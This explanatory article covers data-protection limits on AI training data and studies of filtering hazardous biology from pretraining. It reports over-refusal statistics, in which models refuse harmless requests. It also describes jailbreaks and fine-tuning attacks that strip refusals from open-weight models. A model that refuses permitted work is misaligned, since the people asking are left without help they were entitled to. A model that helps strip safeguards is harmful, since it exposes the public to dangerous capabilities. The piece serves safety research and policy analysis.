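# Data minimisation and the breadth of data that AI safety training needs

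## How language models are trained, and what limiting their data means

Data minimisation is a principle of data-protection law under which an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data that its purpose requires. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name and address or a medical question that someone types into a chatbot from a registered account. The principle is decades older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is hard to apply to them because their developers gather trillions of words, often from people who never expected this use, for purposes that nobody can list in advance.

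Safety can be a reason to keep data as well as to remove it. A chatbot may need to know a good deal about poisons to recognise and refuse a disguised request for help with a poisoning. But a model that was never trained on text about poisons can provide little information about them. Both arguments are plausible, and which one holds may well depend on the kind of data and on when in training the developer removes it.

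### From raw text to assistant

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. The result is a base model, which reliably does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer, because web pages often list questions together.

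Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, is a useful example because the company has described its training in some detail. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and alter them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. English web pages supplied 35% of these, computer code slightly more, scientific and technical text 24%, and web pages in other languages 5%. Reflection repeated some of the material, so 13.7 trillion of the tokens were distinct.

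Before training a model, developers already discard most of the web text they collect. Reflection began with 245 billion raw pages, and had 111 trillion tokens after removing exact copies and setting aside non-English pages. Removing near-copies cut that by about half. Simple rules, such as ones on document length, removed 63% of the remainder, and small models that score writing quality halved it again. This left about 9.7 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the 111 trillion. The dispute is therefore over the grounds for discarding data, not whether to discard any.

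Midtraining (some papers call it annealing) is a short late part of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. Beam's midtraining used 950 billion tokens, most of them code, mathematics and science. Much of this was synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Reflection had other models rewrite licensed textbooks, research papers and forum threads as worked problems and tutorials. It also mixed in some of the earlier pretraining text so that Beam would not lose what it had learned.

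Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It starts with fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case example conversations that the model learns to imitate. Next comes preference training, in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a checking program or a judge model scores them. Developers do most of their explicit refusal training during post-training, but safety examples can be a small share of the data. They made up 1.62% of the example conversations that Reflection used to teach Beam how to behave, and 0.18% of the tokens.

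The stages differ enormously in size. The figures below for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The midtraining column includes the extra training that some developers give a model on long documents.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
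| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 950 billion | over 100 million attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion tokens |

Post-training accounts for less than 1% of the text used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. A rule about data therefore affects each stage very differently. A billion tokens of medical conversation would be about one part in 6,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining data and one part in 45 of its post-training data.

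### Where the text comes from

Companies that keep their models closed disclose much less. European law requires them to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest category on the form. It lists public datasets (including Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages), commercially licensed text, pages collected by the company's own crawler, synthetic text, physical texts the company acquired, and user conversations. For Claude 4, Anthropic also used data from labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

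User conversations raise the most serious privacy questions. Anthropic says the conversations it trains on come from users who send feedback or otherwise choose to allow training. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) reports that six major American developers all train on customer chats by default, that at least two big chatbots offer no way to opt out, and that many developers appear to keep chats indefinitely. Conversations can also reach a model indirectly. For example, Reflection used prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' queries, as starting points for Beam's practice dialogues.

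Outsiders can rarely tell how much of any one kind of text a closed model was trained on. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running survey by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 published training-data summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The lab gave the Claude Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It had earlier complained, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), that most providers cite Common Crawl without giving the version and that none names the specific websites it crawls. Outside researchers studying how a given kind of data affects a model therefore mostly have to use open models or train their own.

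### Two different limits

Data minimisation and data filtering are easy to confuse because both leave a developer with less text. Data filtering means removing text from a training set because of its content, whether or not the text is personal data.

A developer who removes a virology paper explaining how a virus becomes more transmissible from the training corpus is filtering data. Apart from the authors' names, the paper contains no personal data, and data-protection law does not govern its removal. Deleting a user's chat after 30 days, by contrast, is data minimisation, whatever the chat says. Even a pancake recipe in that chat counts as personal data because it relates to an identifiable user, and the company no longer needs it. (European law calls the time limit "storage limitation", but the aim is the same.) The product profile *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI keeps logs from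 its programming interface for 30 days to monitor for abuse. By default, the company does not train on that data.

One document can fall under both limits. Suppose a corpus contains a scam email that names its target and quotes her account number. Blanking out the name and number minimises the data, and the email still teaches what a scam looks like. Deleting every scam email is filtering, with the privacy gain as a by-product. For Beam, Reflection both scrubbed sensitive personal identifiers from all the pretraining data and filtered out sexual content, collections of software exploits and malware source code. When it rewrote forum threads for midtraining, it removed the personal details and kept the technical problem. People still confuse the two partly because the same engineers often do both in one pass. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions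 privacy and dangerous knowledge together as things that data curation can address.

### What "safer" means, and how to count it

Removing training data can affect three of a developer's goals. One is for the model to keep refusing harmful requests under pressure. Most assistants refuse a blunt request for a nerve agent recipe, but they must also withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. A jailbreak might use a false pretext, a role-play, a coded message, or a long friendly conversation that gradually leads up to the request. An open-weight model's refusals must also withstand further training by anyone who downloads it.

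Another goal is calibrated knowledge of harms, the ability to tell a serious danger from a trivial or imaginary one. For example, a model should distinguish the toxic gas produced by mixing bleach and ammonia from a curse in a fantasy novel. If it treats the two alike, it will either alarm a novelist needlessly or reassure someone who is mixing the chemicals.

The third is red-team coverage. Red-teaming means testing a model with hostile or difficult inputs to find its failures, and coverage is the share of the attacks people will attempt that testers have already tried. Nobody can measure that share directly, because nobody has a full list of those attacks, so developers aim for variety instead. Reflection's test suite has 15 categories of harm, with 100 human-written conversations in each. The conversations came from three outside suppliers, and about half are adversarial. During training,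 the company also added attacks that had worked on one version of Beam to the data for the next.

Two measures recur in the research, and lower is better for both. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If the model gives harmful answers to 14 of the harmful requests and refuses 30 of the harmless ones, its attack success rate is 14/200, or 7%, and its over-refusal rate is 30/200, or 15%.

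Neither number means much alone, because a model that refuses everything scores 0% and 100%, and one that answers everything scores 100% and 0%. Real models show this trade-off too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more of the harmless ones.

Beam declined, or steered away from, 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The true attack success rate is probably lower than the remaining 11.1%, because Reflection counted any attempt at an answer as a failure, even one that held back the dangerous details. Beam failed more often on requests between the plainly harmless and the flagrantly harmful, where the model has to judge how serious a harm is. It failed on 29% of permissible but delicate requests, compared with 12% of plainly harmless ones, and on 17% of harmful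 requests with an innocent-looking frame, compared with 5% of flagrantly harmful ones.

### A model that has never seen a fraud

Suppose a developer removes every fraudulent message, and every description of one, from a model's training data. Three people then use the model. The first wants a text message that will trick strangers into paying a fake customs fee on a parcel. The second has received such a message and wants to know whether it is genuine. The third has already paid and asks what happened and what to do now.

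A model trained without examples of scams has no proven ones to draw on when asked to write one, but this gives only limited protection. A fraudulent message is mostly ordinary polite prose with a lie in it, and a capable model can write a polite message about a parcel without having seen a scam. If the request leaves out the word "scam", the model may comply because it cannot recognise what it has been asked for. Removing the virology paper should remove more of the model's ability, because specialised laboratory technique is hard to reconstruct from general fluency.

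In the other two tasks, the model's ignorance is clearly harmful. It has no basis for noticing that the link is odd or that the sum is suspiciously small. It can offer the victim sympathy, but it can't explain how the trick worked or warn that the same people may come back posing as a refund service.

The two standard measures would miss much of this damage. Attack success rate covers the writing task, and over-refusal would count a refusal to help the victim. But if the model wrongly tells the victim that the message is genuine, it has neither refused a harmless request nor answered a harmful one. That response passes under Reflection's rule for harmless requests. A fair test of removing fraud data would also have to count missed frauds and bad advice.

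Blanking out the names and account numbers in the scam messages, by contrast, should have almost no effect on any of the three tasks. Here minimisation does much less harm to safety than filtering may do. For other kinds of data, minimisation could do more harm than filtering.

The argument between breadth and restraint can be tested for a given kind of data by measuring whether removing it raises or lowers a model's failures. A researcher trains two models alike, except that one gets the same quantity of other text in place of the data in question, and then puts both through the same tests. Doing this at full scale is rarely affordable, given that Beam's pretraining alone occupied 6,144 specialised chips for almost four weeks. Researchers therefore use small models, or remove data only from the later and cheaper stages of training. Results from small models can mislead, however. In its own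 trials of data and training methods, Reflection got little signal from models that used fewer than half a billion parameters at a time.

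## What data-protection law requires of training data

The best-known data minimisation rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the organisation using them. The United Kingdom kept this wording when it left the EU, and Brazil and California have similar rules. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of minimisation in machine learning, cite fines of hundreds of millions of dollars for breaking such rules.

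Article 5 of the GDPR sets no maximum size for a dataset. A developer may train on a very large amount of personal data if it can show that its purpose requires that much. Staab and colleagues point out that the GDPR's definition of personal data extends beyond names and account numbers to IP addresses, cookies and records of online behaviour. They also note that engineers who remove the obvious identifiers often overlook public material that the law may still cover. A forum post about the writer's divorce, for example, can be personal data even though anyone can read it.

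### The rule, word by word

"Relevant" means the data must have some bearing on the purpose. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) describes this requirement as a safeguard against stockpiling data for undisclosed purposes, and notes that it fits poorly with machine learning, where developers often reuse old data for new tasks. If a company wants to train a scam detector, the scam messages its users report are relevant, but those users' location histories probably aren't.

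"Adequate" means that there must be enough data for the job. Shanmugam and colleagues give the example of a dataset with too little data about an underrepresented group to support conclusions about it. Adequacy may then require the organisation to process more data, even though people usually cite data minimisation as a reason to collect less. A scam detector trained only on messages sent to young English speakers could fail this part of the rule if the company offers it to Polish pensioners.

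"Limited to what is necessary" means that an organisation must identify the minimum data that will serve its purpose. Under European Commission guidance, organisations should use personal data only where they cannot reasonably do the job another way, and should prefer anonymous data where possible, but it is up to them to assess how much they need. Shanmugam and colleagues mention two questions that remain open: whether the rule obliges an organisation to replace names with codes (pseudonymisation), and whether it must choose ordinary personal data over sensitive data when either would do.

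What counts as data minimisation depends on the purpose of the processing, which is governed by a separate rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. In the Commission's example, a bank that holds a client's data for an account and a loan cannot pass them to insurance firms without the client's explicit consent. How long an organisation may keep the data also depends on the purpose, under a rule called storage limitation.

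Purpose is the part of the law that fits language models worst. If the purpose is "to train a general assistant", almost any text is relevant and no amount is obviously too much. With a narrower purpose, such as "to recognise when a user may be at risk of suicide", a regulator can sensibly ask which conversations the developer needs.

California's rule has a similar structure. Under section 1798.100(c) of its Civil Code, a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which it collected the information. The rule therefore limits how long a business keeps data as well as how much it collects.

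### How regulators test necessity

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data. Consent is one, but a developer can't ask everyone who has posted on the web. Developers therefore often rely on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if it passes a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how the test applies to AI models.

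Suppose a company wants to train its chatbot on a million user conversations, a few of them with people in crisis. It first has to identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and "real and present" rather than speculative, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* summarises the opinion. Fox Rothschild's *How legitimate is your interest when it comes to developing AI models* (2024), a law firm's commentary, lists building an assistant, detecting fraud and improving threat detection among the interests that can qualify. "Making the model safer" is probably too vague, so the company would need a much more precise interest, such as "directing suicidal users to help".

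The second step is necessity. Regulators look at how much personal data the company would process and whether that amount is proportionate to the interest. Fox Rothschild asks whether the company could develop the model without personal data, or with less of it. The company would have to explain why invented conversations wouldn't work, why it needs a million real ones rather than 50,000, and why it needs to know who the users are. If it could have achieved its purpose with less personal data, it fails this step, however worthy the purpose.

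The last step balances the company's interest against the rights of the people whose data it wants. The EDPB expects regulators to consider the circumstances of each case, including the risks that arise while the company develops the model and once people use it. Someone who told a chatbot about a suicide attempt has far more to lose from a leak than someone who asked it to convert ounces to grams. Even if the company passes all three steps, users keep a right to object.

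National regulators take a broadly similar view. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, accepted very large training sets in its 2025 recommendations on AI, provided that developers select and clean the data to avoid unnecessary personal information. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises that minimisation allows developers to process a lot of personal data, as long as they process no more than the purpose needs. Neither regulator offers a formula, and Shanmugam and colleagues found that British and Norwegian guidance mentioned possible techniques, such as dropping uninformative fields or plotting how performance improves with more data, but not concretely enough for developers to apply them consistently.

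### Sensitive data and bias

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Legitimate interest alone is not enough to process such data, and an organisation also needs one of a short list of exceptions. This makes it harder to check a model for discrimination, because a tester usually has to know people's ethnicity to find out whether the model serves one ethnic group worse than another. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law.

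Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. The regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, and according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

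The conditions are strict. In the text published as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the provider must meet all of the following:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the sensitive data and applies up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
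- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same end.

The main change is that more organisations can use the exception. Article 4a now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, including general-purpose chatbots. This wider group can use the exception only for bias that is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers in January 2026 to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, and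 the final text includes that limit. The text creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, so a company that doesn't check for bias can avoid both the paperwork and finding out that its system is biased.

Article 4a covers only some safety work. A company could use it to check whether its chatbot misses signs of crisis more often in one ethnic group than in another. If the company only wants to use health-related conversations to train the chatbot to recognise a crisis, it needs another exception, such as the users' explicit consent.

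The same regulation also addresses data filtering, which is otherwise mostly left to developers. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Its preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. The regulation does not require either, so a provider may rely on other measures if they work.

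### The unfinished reform of the GDPR

The changes to the GDPR itself are in a separate Digital Omnibus proposal, which is not yet law. The European Commission published it in November 2025 with a new Article 88c, which would recognise the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. Developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object among the safeguards. The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data and an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets incidentally.

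The narrower definition of personal data could have mattered most for minimisation, because the principle does not apply to data outside the definition. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in February 2026. They also saw no need for a new legitimate-interest rule, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that member states had also come out against Article 88c.

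On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymisation, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The legal basis would still be Article 6 of the GDPR, and people could still object. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the current definition of personal data and added safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data in training. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. The existing GDPR applies in the meantime.

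### Necessity as a calculation

Computer scientists have tried to give "necessary" a precise meaning. Let D be the full dataset and D′ a smaller set taken from it. Let L(D) be the loss, meaning some measure of the errors that a model makes after training on D. The task is then to find the smallest D′ for which

L(D′) ≤ L(D) + ε

where ε is the extra error that the developer will tolerate. Any data outside D′ are unnecessary by this definition, because the model performs almost as well without them.

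Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, use a finer-grained version. They treat the dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and decide separately whether to keep each cell. The method might keep one loan applicant's medical history and delete another's. Computing the exact best choice of cells is intractable, so they tested several approximate methods. On records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign, the best method discarded more than 80% of the data with a 2% drop in accuracy. Keeping only 6.25% of the data lowered accuracy by 5%.

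The experiments also revealed two difficulties for the law. First, when Ganesh and colleagues ran the same method on the bank data five times with different random settings, no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26%. Many different sets of "necessary" data may therefore each be sufficient for the purpose. Second, smaller datasets did not reliably protect privacy. An attacker who held the original images from a collection of handwritten digits could match them to their minimised versions almost perfectly, even after most methods had removed about 80% of the data. When the researchers made privacy an explicit goal, choosing deletions partly by how distinctive each feature was, they more than halved this risk for the same loss of accuracy.

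Shanmugam and colleagues ask when a company should stop collecting data. A model typically improves slowly while it has very little data, then steadily, and then hardly at all. Their method fits a curve to the model's performance as the data come in and stops collection once the slope falls below a chosen threshold. It needs to model each phase separately because the simpler curves they tried tended to overestimate the benefit of more data. They argue that a company would struggle to justify further collection as "necessary" once the curve is flat.

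These results come from small prediction tasks and recommender systems, and they may not carry over to language models. Ganesh and colleagues could retrain their models many times to see how each deletion affected performance, which is rarely affordable with a large language model. A language model also has many uses, so it is less clear which errors L should count.

### Five hundred people in crisis

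The choice of L alone can decide the answer. Suppose that 500 of the million conversations involve people in crisis. A model trained on all million conversations mishandles 10% of crisis cases, while a model trained without those 500 mishandles 60%. Suppose also that both models get 5% of all other cases wrong, that the test cases have the same mix as the training data, and that the developer will tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points.

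Crisis cases make up 0.05% of the total, so the average error rises by 0.025 percentage points (0.0005 × 50). That is a quarter of what the developer will tolerate, so the crisis conversations count as unnecessary under the test. But among 500 people in crisis, the model now fails 300 instead of 50.

| What L measures | With the 500 records | Without them | Increase in points | Are they necessary? |
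|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over all cases | 5.0025% | 5.0275% | 0.025 | No |
| Average error, with each crisis case counted 100 times | 5.24% | 7.62% | 2.38 | Yes |
| Error on crisis cases only | 10% | 60% | 50 | Yes |

The data and both models are the same in every row. Only the developer's view of which mistakes matter has changed.

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization (2020)* compares two data-minimisation rules in real recommender systems. One protects average performance across users, and the other protects each user's performance separately. Systems could usually satisfy the first rule with less data, but the stable average concealed substantial effects on individuals. *What Data is Really Necessary? (2025)* therefore looks for the smallest amount of data for each user that meets a performance target, instead of allowing everyone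 the same number of records. A language model developer could adapt this idea by setting a separate limit for each group of cases, so that better answers about recipes cannot offset failures on questions about suicide.

An automated method might never delete the 500 crisis records, though. Ganesh and colleagues expect minimisation to remove data that resemble the majority, because the remaining records can substitute for them. Deleting half a million routine conversations removes far more data than deleting 500 unusual ones, and may reduce accuracy less. The crisis records are more likely to be deleted when someone reviews the data one category at a time. A privacy lawyer might reasonably ask whether the company needs its mental-health conversations, and an engineer who checks the average error will say no. If the records are kept, the people in them stay exposed to a breach while most other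 users' data are deleted.

The data a company can justify using therefore depends on its stated purpose. If the purpose is to improve the assistant in general, average error is the obvious measure and the crisis records look dispensable. If the purpose is to recognise people in crisis, the company has a strong case for using those 500 conversations but a much weaker case for using the other 999,500, because it needs only enough of them to teach the model what an ordinary conversation looks like.

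### The dispute over safety as a purpose

Supporters of looser rules worry that minimisation will prevent useful work. Shanmugam and colleagues quote one critic's fear that following the principle "would sacrifice considerable social benefit". *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, favours both the new legitimate-interest rule and the exception for incidental sensitive data.

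The argument can be made for safety, because attackers keep inventing new methods and a developer cannot know in advance which conversations will reveal the next one. The developer may delete a record before it can prove that the record was needed. The argument seems stronger for fairness, since testers can't measure a gap between groups without some way of telling the groups apart. EU lawmakers have largely accepted the fairness argument and created an exception for it in Article 4a, but they have not created an equivalent exception for safety.

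Privacy groups see the reform very differently. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that a specific rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. In *KI*, the campaign group noyb called a leaked September draft of the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. On noyb's reading, the draft would have put companies' interests ahead of people's rights in almost every case, including for people who had never used the companies' products. Regulators make the more modest point that the GDPR already allows developers to rely on legitimate interest and to use large datasets if they can justify them.

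The regulators seem right that current law leaves room for safety training. A company that wants to keep the crisis conversations can name the failure it hopes to prevent and show how much worse that failure gets without them, although it also needs an exception for health data. If the company gives its purpose only as "safety", the necessity test would exclude nothing, because any conversation might one day help to make a model safer.

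The developers' best reply is that proving each kind of data is needed, by retraining a large model without it, would be so expensive that a rule demanding such proof would in practice forbid much data that does help. Regulators have not asked for that much, but they also have not said what lesser proof would be enough, such as an experiment on a smaller model or on the fine-tuning stage alone. Until they do, a cautious company may delete rare and sensitive records simply because they are the hardest to defend.

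## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

Researchers have trained models that differ only in whether their training data included text about dangerous biology, though such comparisons are expensive. Most of this text is published science, so developers decide whether to keep it. The case for removing it is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its own chatbot can screen questions and answers, but once people have downloaded a model's parameters, they can train it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. Existing safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps (small adjustments of the parameters) of such training. If the model never learned the dangerous facts, an attacker has to teach it those facts first.

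*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on complete data and some on filtered data. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover harmless facts that someone with dangerous knowledge would probably also know.

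### From keyword list to classifier

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of keywords drawn from a collection of 24,453 scientific papers that the WMDP-Bio team had selected as close to the hazardous subject matter. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read about 15,000 of these papers, extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

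A program searched every pretraining document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed immediately, and the program flagged the rest, which generally contained two or more of the terms. This stage takes very little compute because it needs only ordinary text search.

On a set of labelled documents that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which are weak evidence of a weapons programme.

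The second stage is a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that each flagged document is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on almost 200,000 documents. Some were hazardous papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, because the same facts can appear outside scientific journals. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the classifier to reject any document with a probability above about 1%.

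They concentrated on two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining.
- The weak filter treats pretraining in the same way, but in midtraining it deletes only what the classifier also rejects, which was 4.96% of the documents. The team filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

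The pretraining corpus had about 410 million documents, so each filter deleted roughly 34.5 million of them at that stage.

Each model then trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount. One training run took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the filter and applying both stages to the whole corpus would take about 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many, so filtering adds very little to the computation a developer already needs to train a model.

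### Testing for ignorance

Each question on WMDP-Bio has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer every time scores 46%. Correct answers are probably longer because question writers add qualifications to make them accurate. A model can exploit such patterns without knowing any virology, so even a filter that worked perfectly might appear to have failed.

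To see how common the problem was, the team gave three other models only the answer choices, without the questions. They scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the team discarded these, leaving 868.

They also used a version of the test that never shows the model the four answers together. It scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question, corrected for length. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the answers, most of the tricks stop working.

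The measured effect of filtering depends heavily on the test. On the original questions, the strong filter cut accuracy from 53% to 40%, which suggests the model retained a fair amount of hazardous knowledge. But when the model had to judge each answer separately, its accuracy was no better than chance.

| Model | Biology test without the 405 easy questions | Biology test, answers judged separately | Average of four general tests |
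|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

An alternative explanation is that the filter also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them remained.

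The general tests, which cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading, show no clear damage from filtering. The strong filter lowered scores by half a point on average. The weak filter seems to have helped, but almost all of the gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage and may well be noise.

Even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring 53% on the full biology test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size. A test of facts also can't measure how well a model could guide someone through laboratory work, which requires planning and troubleshooting as well. The results are good evidence that filtering prevents a small model from learning specialised facts, but weaker evidence about how much it would reduce the danger from a large one.

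*Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (Chen et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's use of the same approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to find whole documents to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite these results alongside *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that this kind of filtering is effective and hard to undo.

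### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next simulated an attacker who had downloaded the models by fine-tuning each one on the collection of hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still performed well below the unfiltered model. The team reported more than ten times the tamper resistance of the best earlier safeguards.

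In the revised version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned the models on 80,000 of the documents that their own classifier rated most hazardous. This attack worked less well than fine-tuning on the scientific papers.

One safeguard compared with filtering was circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous topic. Before any tampering, the two performed about equally well. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models remained as ignorant of hazardous biology as before. This is probably because circuit breaking only hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas a filtered model has little such knowledge to uncover. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons, and they could remove a safeguard like circuit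 breaking without knowing it was there.

The team also tried adding fake papers containing false biology to the midtraining data, in the hope that teaching models wrong facts would protect better than only leaving out the right ones. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

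It is debatable how much protection 10,000 steps gives. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect attackers to be limited by a lack of suitable text instead. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This argument seems reasonable for an amateur working alone, but it is much less reassuring for a government or a well-funded group. They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

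### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous facts that someone provides. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts, but the filtered models did well when given the abstract, much like the unfiltered one.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

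In 2025 the team played down the danger from models with search tools, arguing that a person could use the same tool without the model. That argument was more convincing when chatbots mostly answered one question at a time. An agent that can find forty papers, reconcile their methods and plan the next step does work that a novice could not do with a search engine. As models get better at this kind of work, it matters less whether they remember the facts themselves.

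The ability to use supplied facts could be an advantage in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter sensitive material out of the training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher, for example, would still have access to it. But nobody can enforce this restriction on a model that runs on someone else's computer.

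### The harmless text that goes too

O'Brien and colleagues published a sample of the midtraining documents that the weak filter deleted after the classifier had checked and rejected each one. The sample includes a review of whether infections help to cause Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B. It also includes an article about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

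The team did not measure how often the filter was wrong on the real training data, because that would have meant labelling a very large number of documents, but they think the error rate is high. Their figures support this. Removing only the documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be hazardous would have deleted 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter deleted.

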